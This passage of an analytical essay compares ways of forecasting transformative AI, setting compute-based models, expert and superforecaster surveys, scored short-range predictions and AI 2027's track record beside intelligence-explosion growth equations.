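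When the institute asked the superforecasters directly about TAI, they gave much later dates than either model produced from their inputs. Their median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, compared with about 35% in Cotra's model and 53% in the Direct Approach. The experts gave 16%, compared with 65% in the Direct Approach.

Part of this gap comes from the definition. The survey defined TAI as world output growing by more than 15% in a year, which could require years of investment and adoption after the necessary AI exists. The superforecasters gave AGI, which included cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, a 13% chance by 2070, still well below 35%. If they had accepted Cotra's requirement, a 3.75% forecast would mean that affordable computation had only about a one-in-nine chance of producing such growth by 2070. Hadshar thinks they probably did not accept the model's assumptions.

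Their direct answers also conflict with one another. The same survey's superforecasters gave 15% growth a 3.75% chance by 2070 but a 3% chance by 2100, and one person couldn't consistently hold both views. About 26% of them gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. A forecaster who distrusts the compute models therefore can't simply assume that these overall dates are better considered.

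### Weighing models against judgements

Epoch AI's literature review compared a wider set of forecasts, most of them from 2022 or earlier. The weighted average of five models gave a 27% chance of TAI or AGI by 2050 and a median date of 2089. The average of five judgement-based forecasts gave a 57% chance by 2050 and a median date of 2045. In this set, the judgement-based forecasts put advanced AI earlier than the models did, the reverse of the tournament result.

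Much of the gap depends on which models Epoch AI included. Biological anchors, with half of the weight among the models, had a median of 2052. A further 28% went to "semi-informative priors", which ignores the details of AI and treats each year of research as a trial that has failed so far. Its simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

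m ÷ (n + m + 1)

The field was founded in 1956, so there had been 64 failures by 2020, and the chance of success by 2036 would be 16 ÷ 81, or 20%. The rule assumes an even chance of success on the first trial, which the model's author considered far too generous. With more sensible starting values, the model gives 11% by 2050. Another model in the review extrapolates from the few times in history when economic growth became much faster, and it gives 8%.

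Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with a median of 2043, got 40% of the weight among the judgement-based forecasts, the largest share. The prediction site Metaculus got 23%, and the 2022 survey of AI researchers got only 8%. The staff members whose opinions produced these weights disagreed a good deal. One gave biological anchors 83% of the models' weight, and another gave 42%.

The two groups are not independent, so averaging 2089 and 2045 to get a date in the 2060s would be misleading. People who forecast AI have usually seen the models and the trends. Cotra appears in both lists, and the personal forecast of 2040 was an update of the biological anchors model. Samotsvety's dates had become earlier partly because its members had shifted towards models of recent progress.

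Counting the same evidence twice distorts a forecast. For example, an expert might start with a 20% chance of AGI by some date, or odds of 1 to 4. The expert then sees a trend that is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by that date as it is otherwise, and raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. If an analyst updates the 43% again for the same trend, the odds become 9 to 4, or 69%. Averaging the trend with the expert's estimate also double counts the trend, but less severely. If the estimate is based 70% on the trend and 30% on other knowledge, an equal average gives the trend 85% of the weight.

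Epoch AI partly avoided this by keeping models and judgements separate. It described models as suitable for forming an initial view and judgements as closer to a final one. Replacing individual inputs, as Hadshar did, has two further advantages. Each quantity enters the calculation once, from either a trend or a forecast, and readers can see what people disagree about. An average of 2036 and 2065 would hide that much of the difference is over how fast companies will raise their spending.

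### Algorithms, the least certain input

Estimates of algorithmic progress have risen far more than estimates of hardware progress. The table converts them all into the factor by which the computation needed for a given performance falls each year.

| Estimate | Annual factor |
|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption, 2020 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| ImageNet training, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 |
| Superforecasters on ImageNet, 2022 | 1.5 |
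| Epoch AI's historical estimate, 2022 | 2.5 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | 6 |

The newest figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which relates a model's benchmark-based capability *C* to its training compute *F* by

C = k × ln F + b

where *k* is the benefit of more computation and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, each trained with a single recipe, so that differences in algorithms didn't confuse the result. This gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

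Two of the LLaMA generations imply a factor of 4 or 5, but the third implies 20, and nobody has explained why. The full range for the factor is 1 to 50. In the worked example with Epoch AI's spending trend, a factor of 6 brings the date forward from 2033 to 2030. A factor of 50 puts the date less than four years after 2023, and a factor of 1 puts it 23 years after.

Faster algorithms also make the dispute over spending less important. With a factor of six in both columns of the example, the superforecasters' slow growth in spending delays TAI by little more than a year. But that calculation understates the delay, because it assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without bigger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little or even hurt in small runs and become valuable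 only in large ones. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers tested for this by adding well-known improvements to a small version of GPT-2 and measuring how much computation each one saved. They classed some, such as layer normalisation, as useful at any scale, but suspected that the most important advances depend on large amounts of computation. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate omits this dependence on scale because the data were too limited to test it.

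Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 favour the higher estimates. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had usually been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available when they came out, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, counting the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because the statement covers only "most" models.

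If outsiders overestimate the computation behind the newest models, they also underestimate progress in algorithms, because they credit hardware with gains that came from better methods. If their figures were right two years ago but are now three times too high for the best models, the true annual gain from algorithms would be 1.7 times their estimate. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many leading models, have no compute figure, so errors of this size would be hard to notice.

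Cotra's scale measures training compute in terms of 2020 algorithms, so where current models stand on it depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If the compute requirement halves every three years, six years of progress make GPT-6 Astra's training equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the requirement falls sixfold each year, the same training is equivalent to about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP. The difference is four orders of magnitude, or about twelve years of progress at the rates Cotra originally assumed.

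Recent data also weaken the Direct Approach's use of loss to set the requirement. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 12 points lower. Reinforcement learning had made the models more capable without making them better at predicting text. The Direct Approach's requirement accounts for this route to advanced AI only as an upper bound.

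Loss has not followed a steady trend either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, though progress in capabilities did not speed up nearly as much. A forecast based on the earlier rate would have missed this change, and there is less than a year of data on the new rate.

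Both original forecasts moved earlier as people updated the inputs. Epoch AI raised its growth rates for spending and algorithms in October 2023, and the Direct Approach's median moved from 2036 to 2029. The spending rate rose because Epoch fitted the trend to all significant training runs instead of only the largest. Cotra's median had moved from 2050 to 2040 by 2022. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra starts from METR's measurements of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, an effect the 2020 model left out.

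## How trend-based and elicited forecasts have scored

Nobody can yet check a forecast that puts AGI in 2050. But many people who make such forecasts have also predicted what AI would do within a year or two, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened. Most predictions about what AI could do underestimated the pace of progress. Forecasters who extended a measured trend did better, but mainly when they used the recent, faster trend.

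### Scoring a probability

Forecasting tournaments usually grade probabilities with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, its simplest form is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Certainty in the right answer scores 0, certainty in the wrong one scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

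AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these probabilities have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

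A single result proves little, because if someone gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events, about ten should happen. Tournaments therefore average scores over many questions. Combining forecasts has also improved accuracy in tournaments. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports a score of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters.

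Long-range forecasts are hard to score even when part of the forecast can be checked. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027. If 2027 passes without it, a person who said 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01 and a person who said 1% will get 0.0001, a difference that would barely affect an average. For now, the only available test is whether the same people and methods forecast well over short periods.

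### The same people on 2026 and 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute built such a test into the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which produced the 2050 date. LEAP surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The August and September 2025 wave included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Because the same people forecast both benchmark scores and the arrival of AGI, their short-range record may eventually show whose long-range views deserve more weight.

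The wave that closed in May 2026 included three questions that make a rough timeline.

| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| First 80% time horizon of at least eight hours | 2030 | 2028 |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

The longest 80% horizon nearly reached the survey's forecast for 2026 while the survey was still open. It was 1.5 hours when the survey began on April 20. On May 8, with more than seven months of the year left, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

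The expert median was close to an extrapolation of the slower trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is METR's long-run average. But the experts' median answer to the next question allowed four years to go from 3.4 hours to eight. That is 1.2 doublings, so each would take more than three years. The superforecasters' answers imply doublings of about 20 months. The medians of two questions need not come from the same person, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large slowdown.

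At four months per doubling, going from 3.1 to eight hours takes less than six months, which seems to be roughly what happened. METR's November results suggest an 80% horizon of about eight hours, some four years before the experts' median date.

The experts' near-term and long-term answers are consistent with each other. If AGI required an 80% horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, that would be eight doublings beyond eight hours. At the experts' implied pace, those doublings would take 26 years, from 2030 to 2056. At four months each, they would take less than three years. A late date for AGI therefore follows from the slowdown implied by the experts' near-term answers, but that slowdown has not happened.

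A panellist could accept the fast trend and still forecast AGI in 2050. METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, and LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system that can do every mainly non-physical occupation, meets a price limit and is on sale. But that panellist would have to expect AI to complete year-long software projects before 2030 and then need two more decades for the rest of office work.

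Surprises have so far changed the panel's long-range views only a little. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose further, from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters now give earlier dates than the experts for both the eight-hour horizon and AGI.

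### Forecasting what the panel will say

For some LEAP questions, panellists predict what other panellists will think. One question in 2025 described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, and critics objected that it was a predicted share of votes.

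The two can be very different. One forecaster might be sure that the panel will split, with 23% choosing "rapid" and everyone else choosing something slower. Another might see a 23% chance of a transformation so obvious that the whole panel chooses "rapid". Both should answer 23%, but only the second thinks a majority might well choose "rapid". The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote the result as a forecast of what panellists would say.

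The AGI question has a milder version of this problem. It asks for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which that happens. The answer is a real probability, but it is the probability that the panel will agree, which may differ from the probability that AGI will exist. If a system met the definition in 2040 and most panellists took five years to accept it, the correct answer would be 2045. A majority might also accept a system that falls short of the definition.

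Tournament questions need clear-cut answers, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* objects that real situations are rarely so well defined. The institute uses a panel vote so that it can settle a vague question without inventing an exact test for AGI. As a result, the AGI dates partly forecast how quickly experts change their minds.

### Predictions and results

The table sets some forecasts that have come due, or that events have already passed, beside the latest results.

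| Forecast | Who and when | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd, August 2025 | 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro | Median LEAP expert, late 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
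| Results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Mathematical Olympiad | Tournament forecasters, 2022 | Average chance of 24.6% (experts) and 9.7% (superforecasters) for the results AI reached | All reached by July 2025 |
| AI solves a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of original problems that usually take specialist mathematicians hours or days. In 2025, only 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to be able to solve nearly all of them by the end of 2030. Todd, who joined the panel that August, expected faster progress than most, but the date he forecast was still more than three years too late.

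The experts' miss on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, looks worse in percentages than it was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey run from November 20 to December 20, 2025, when the hard part had 15 problems, each worth almost seven percentage points. The four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Then OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts had in effect predicted two for 2026 and five for 2030. Todd gives an even higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025.

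The revenue figures need more care because the two companies count differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales through partners, and a widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI turned out to have been raised to match that method. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) puts OpenAI at about $50 billion at the end of November. Adding Todd's September figure of about $65 billion for Anthropic gives about $115 billion, still well above the superforecasters' estimate.

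The tournament's benchmark results separate its two groups more clearly. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU covers exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

| Result reached by AI | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
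| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An earlier contest had a similar result. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on MATH and other benchmarks, and the actual scores were at the far optimistic end of what AI experts and superforecasters had predicted. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind made the largest errors. Steinhardt and the crowd on the prediction site Metaculus did best. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had corrected much of their error, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

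The experts' advantage may come more from general optimism about technology than from knowledge of AI. The same tournament included questions about climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts had predicted $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had predicted 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their errors smaller on AI and larger on climate technology. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate.

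### The mathematics forecast

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which closed in September 2025, included a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems of which mathematicians had solved one. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on September 8 that an internal AI system had proved that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Ten weeks later, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, settled the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, with a Lean proof of 17 million lines. Independent mathematicians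 ran several proof-checkers over it and confirmed every step (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports a controversy over the Navier–Stokes result. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent nearly a year on related problems using OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions. The dispute is about credit and does not affect the forecast, because LEAP's question also counts substantial help from AI.

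The panel's 10% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. The survey of researchers is harder to score because its median of 2054 doesn't show how much probability it gave to early years, which depends on the spread. The 2023 forecast for HLMI reached 10% after about a sixth of the time to its median date. With the same spread, a forecast with a median of 2054 would have given only about a 2–4% chance of success by September 2026.

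These forecasts missed partly because nobody outside the companies could see the relevant model. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the model had been in training only since late August. On September 1, OpenAI set it on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems, with as many as 10,000 agents running at once for about 88 hours. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

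Trend extrapolation was little help here, because the number of Millennium problems solved by AI had always been zero. A forecaster had to use something like FrontierMath as a stand-in and guess how far its problems were from open research. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

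### How the trends themselves did

METR's first published trend can be checked against a later measurement. In March 2025, the best 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes. Extending it by 20 months at the long-run doubling time of seven months gives six hours for November 2026. Using a four-month doubling time, close to the recent pace, gives 27 hours. The measured figure was about 40 hours, on a new set of tasks. Both forecasts were too low, but the faster trend was much closer.

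Todd usually forecasts halfway between the two trends, which would have given about 13 hours. For three of the five formal forecasts he graded in October 2026, the outcome fell within his stated range. For the other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, he predicted much slower progress than occurred. He forecast an 80% horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, with a range of five to nine. That was twice the usual answer on the panel and looks about right.

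Todd also identifies a mathematical mistake, which is to extend benchmark scores in a straight line. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster should instead extend the log-odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). On FrontierMath, for example, the best score was about 2% at the end of November 2024 and 40% at the end of 2025. A straight line through those two scores reaches 66% in September 2026, while a straight line through their log-odds reaches 88%. The actual score was 94%. However, it is easier to choose the right curve after seeing the result, and two scores are little evidence of a trend.

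The tournament offers broader evidence for extrapolation. On the questions that had resolved, individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not demonstrably more accurate than the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favours simple rules. An algorithm that predicts no change would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, so these results support mechanical forecasting in general more than any particular AI trend.

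Forecasts of AI progress have been too fast on some measures and too slow on others. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. They answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Partway through that period, OpenAI announced its model o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, already above the median end-of-2025 forecast among those who had answered by then. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, respondents predicted 88%, but the best model reached 81%. The AI companies earned about twice what respondents expected.

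Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey as a way to track something like the worldview of AI 2027, in which automated research leads to a surge in capabilities. People who hold that view did well in the survey. Daniel Kokotajlo ranked 41st of 413, and two colleagues ranked 10th and 16th, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, because they predicted too much progress on both. A forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence reported a similar record in the same survey, having predicted slightly too much progress on benchmarks and far too little revenue.

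Greenblatt's record for 2025 supports the same conclusion. Greenblatt had found some arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling, and they implied that the 50% time horizon could reach eight hours by August. GPT-5 had just reached a little over two hours. Todd's claim that almost everybody underestimated AI is true of the large panels and of 2026, but in 2025 people who followed the field closely made errors in both directions.

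### AI 2027 against events

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is unusual among forecasts because it sets out a whole sequence of events with numbers attached, which lets its makers estimate how fast events are unfolding relative to the forecast. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are taking twice as long. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the pace at about 65% in February. Lifland and colleagues raised this to 70–90% in August.

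They turn the pace into a date by stretching the scenario:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) ÷ pace

The scenario reaches full automation of coding around the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months, until December 2027. At 75% it would take 28 months, until August 2027, and at 90% it would happen in March 2027. This calculation assumes a constant pace, but the scenario relies on growth in computing power, which may slow. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in February, the start of the takeoff moved to mid-2028.

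The average hides large differences between predictions. SWE-bench Verified scores were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In September 2026, Anthropic's was far above the $38 billion that the scenario predicted for the largest AI company. The 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central path, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the project's published chart, which contained an error.

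Political events have matched the scenario less well. In the scenario, the Chinese government had brought the country's AI companies into one project by mid-2026, and Lifland and colleagues see no sign of that. They say their biggest numerical error was in forecasting public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They came closer on the gap between Chinese models and the best American ones, which they put at six months and the Epoch Capabilities Index suggests is about four.

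The headline pace also depends on how they combine the predictions. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August they dropped the old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks on which progress had been slow, so some of the rise since February may come from grading a different set of predictions. They also grade their own predictions, although they publish the individual predictions and results.

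Even so, a scenario that many readers considered extreme was among the more accurate forecasts of its time. It was somewhat too fast overall, while most of LEAP's benchmark forecasts were years too slow. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research had moved five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November.

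### The economy and the company leaders

Forecasters have done better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd, who expected the same, finds none. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) reports that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economy did grow at an annual rate of 4.3%, partly because companies were investing heavily in building AI systems. This is different from the gains from using those systems, which forecasters expected to arrive slowly.

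Use of AI at work grew slightly faster than the panel expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The same forecasters were off by years on benchmarks, somewhat low on revenue and use, and right about the wider economy. This record weakens the case for discarding their AGI date altogether, because LEAP's AGI has to be a commercial product cheap enough to replace professionals, and the panel has so far been right about how slowly abilities turn into economic change.

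Leaders of AI companies have tended to make the opposite error, predicting milestones too early. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, which it did not. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out that Musk had also promised fully autonomous driving within about a year in almost every year from 2015. A forecast that always places an event about a year away gives no information about when it will happen.

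Todd nevertheless thinks that company leaders as a group were only a little too optimistic. Over the past year and a half, a listener who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. This rule is useful but generous, since it counts a forecast as right even if the result takes three times as long as predicted, and people remember bold predictions that nearly came true. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That forecast has about a year left, or more than two under Todd's rule.

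### From short-range accuracy to long-range dates

How strongly the benchmark results favor the tournament's experts over its superforecasters depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, each group's probabilities for them can be multiplied together, and the experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence. But three of the outcomes were scores of language models, two were about mathematics, and all four depended on whether companies kept making such models larger and better. If the four were effectively one event, the ratio would be between two and four, which is weak evidence.

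The same problem affects the 2026 record. FrontierMath scores, time horizons and revenue all rose during one period of rapid progress, which also produced the mathematical proofs. A forecaster who always expects fast progress would score well over these months but badly over a slow decade. Nobody has a comparable set of scored forecasts from a time when AI stalled.

The questions that resolve first are also a biased sample. A benchmark score can go from 2% to 94% in under two years, and it settles the forecast immediately. Forecasts about robots, employment or scientific productivity take much longer to resolve, and progress in those areas may be slower. People can also overestimate technological progress, as they did in the hydrogen and carbon-capture forecasts.

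Older research gives little reason to trust experts on distant dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, now chief scientist of the institute that runs LEAP, in which political experts forecast worse than crude statistical extrapolation. The 2016 survey team hoped that technology would be easier to forecast than politics, because long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular. That regularity mainly supports extending trends, whether a program or an expert does it.

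In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those of predictions that had already failed. LEAP's date of 2050, 24 years away, falls in the same range, as did the 2047 date that researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. In 2016, though, the researchers' date was 45 years away.

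Todd has separate reasons for giving the older superforecasts little weight. They date from 2022, before ChatGPT, and included forecasts of computing power that were badly wrong. Superforecasters also earned that title by forecasting political questions over short periods. Newer forecasts from LEAP's superforecasters meet some of these objections. They give AGI about a 40% chance by 2047, while the 2022 tournament's superforecasters gave it a 13% chance by 2070. The two forecasts used different definitions of AGI and came from different groups.

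In the tournament, forecasters who did well on the resolved short-range questions held about the same views on catastrophic risks by 2100 as those who did badly. Short-range accuracy might still help identify whose long-range forecasts to believe, but the results show no sign of this. The 2100 questions were about risk rather than the date of AGI, and most of the short-range questions had nothing to do with AI.

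The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the experts will have given the correct answer nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given the correct answer only 1.09 times as much probability as the experts did, which would be little evidence that they forecast better.

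## How takeoff models depend on the present pace of research

No forecast of takeoff can be tested yet, because no company has fully automated its AI research. Forecasters therefore model takeoff as a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI. Each round adds research labour, but each further improvement is harder to find. The loop accelerates if the added labour outweighs the growing difficulty, and otherwise dies down.

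Automating AI research could add far more labour than the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. A model produces roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. If expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

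### The growth equation

Most models of the loop borrow an equation from the economics of innovation. If *A* is the quality of a company's software and *L* is its research labour, then

growth rate of A = c × A^(−β) × L^λ

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With *β* = 1, doubling *A* halves its growth rate unless labour increases. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra labour helps. Economists usually assume that it is at most 1, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's efforts.

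While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies hire. Software growth then settles at *λ* ÷ *β* times the growth rate of labour, where the two effects cancel. Forecasters call this ratio *r*. If *r* is 1.5, software quality doubles one and a half times for every doubling of research labour.

When AI supplies the labour, *L* no longer depends on hiring. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

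growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If *r* is above 1, *λ* is larger than *β*, and every improvement raises the growth rate. If *r* is below 1, every improvement lowers it, and progress slows even though AI does all the work. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the last. The doublings take 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 60 months. If the first doubling takes six months instead, all these times halve and the total is 30 months. Real progress would hit physical limits before the series ended, so the table shows the time for ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement.

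| Length of each doubling | First doubling takes 12 months | First doubling takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the previous one | 54 months | 27 months |
| Same as the previous one | 120 months | 60 months |
| 125% of the previous one | 399 months | 200 months |

Changing the present pace of research multiplies the time until every predicted date by the same factor, while *r* determines whether successive doublings get shorter or longer.

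Chan and colleagues did this calculation with estimates from past AI research, which average *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. They assumed the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on the *Rosetta Stone* estimate that algorithms improve about sixfold a year. In their calculation, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months, or after 34 months if the first doubling takes nine. Their *λ* is also above the usual maximum of 1. With *λ* = 1, the same *r* and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months.

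### Estimating r from past progress

Evidence about the recent pace also affects the predicted shape of takeoff, because researchers estimate *r* by dividing past growth in software by past growth in research labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts growth in efficiency at about 2.5-fold a year and growth in labour at about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this makes *r* 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. If efficiency had grown twofold a year, *r* would be 0.81, and at threefold it would be 1.28. Published estimates of efficiency growth span a far wider range than twofold to threefold.

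Tadepalli also argues that a self-sustaining acceleration requires the returns on both efficiency and capability to be above 1. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI still cannot do, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

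Tadepalli estimated the returns on capability by combining METR's time-horizon trend with the lengths of the tasks in METR's suite. On this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This puts the returns on capability at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it reflects ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on one measurement, the pace of efficiency progress. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

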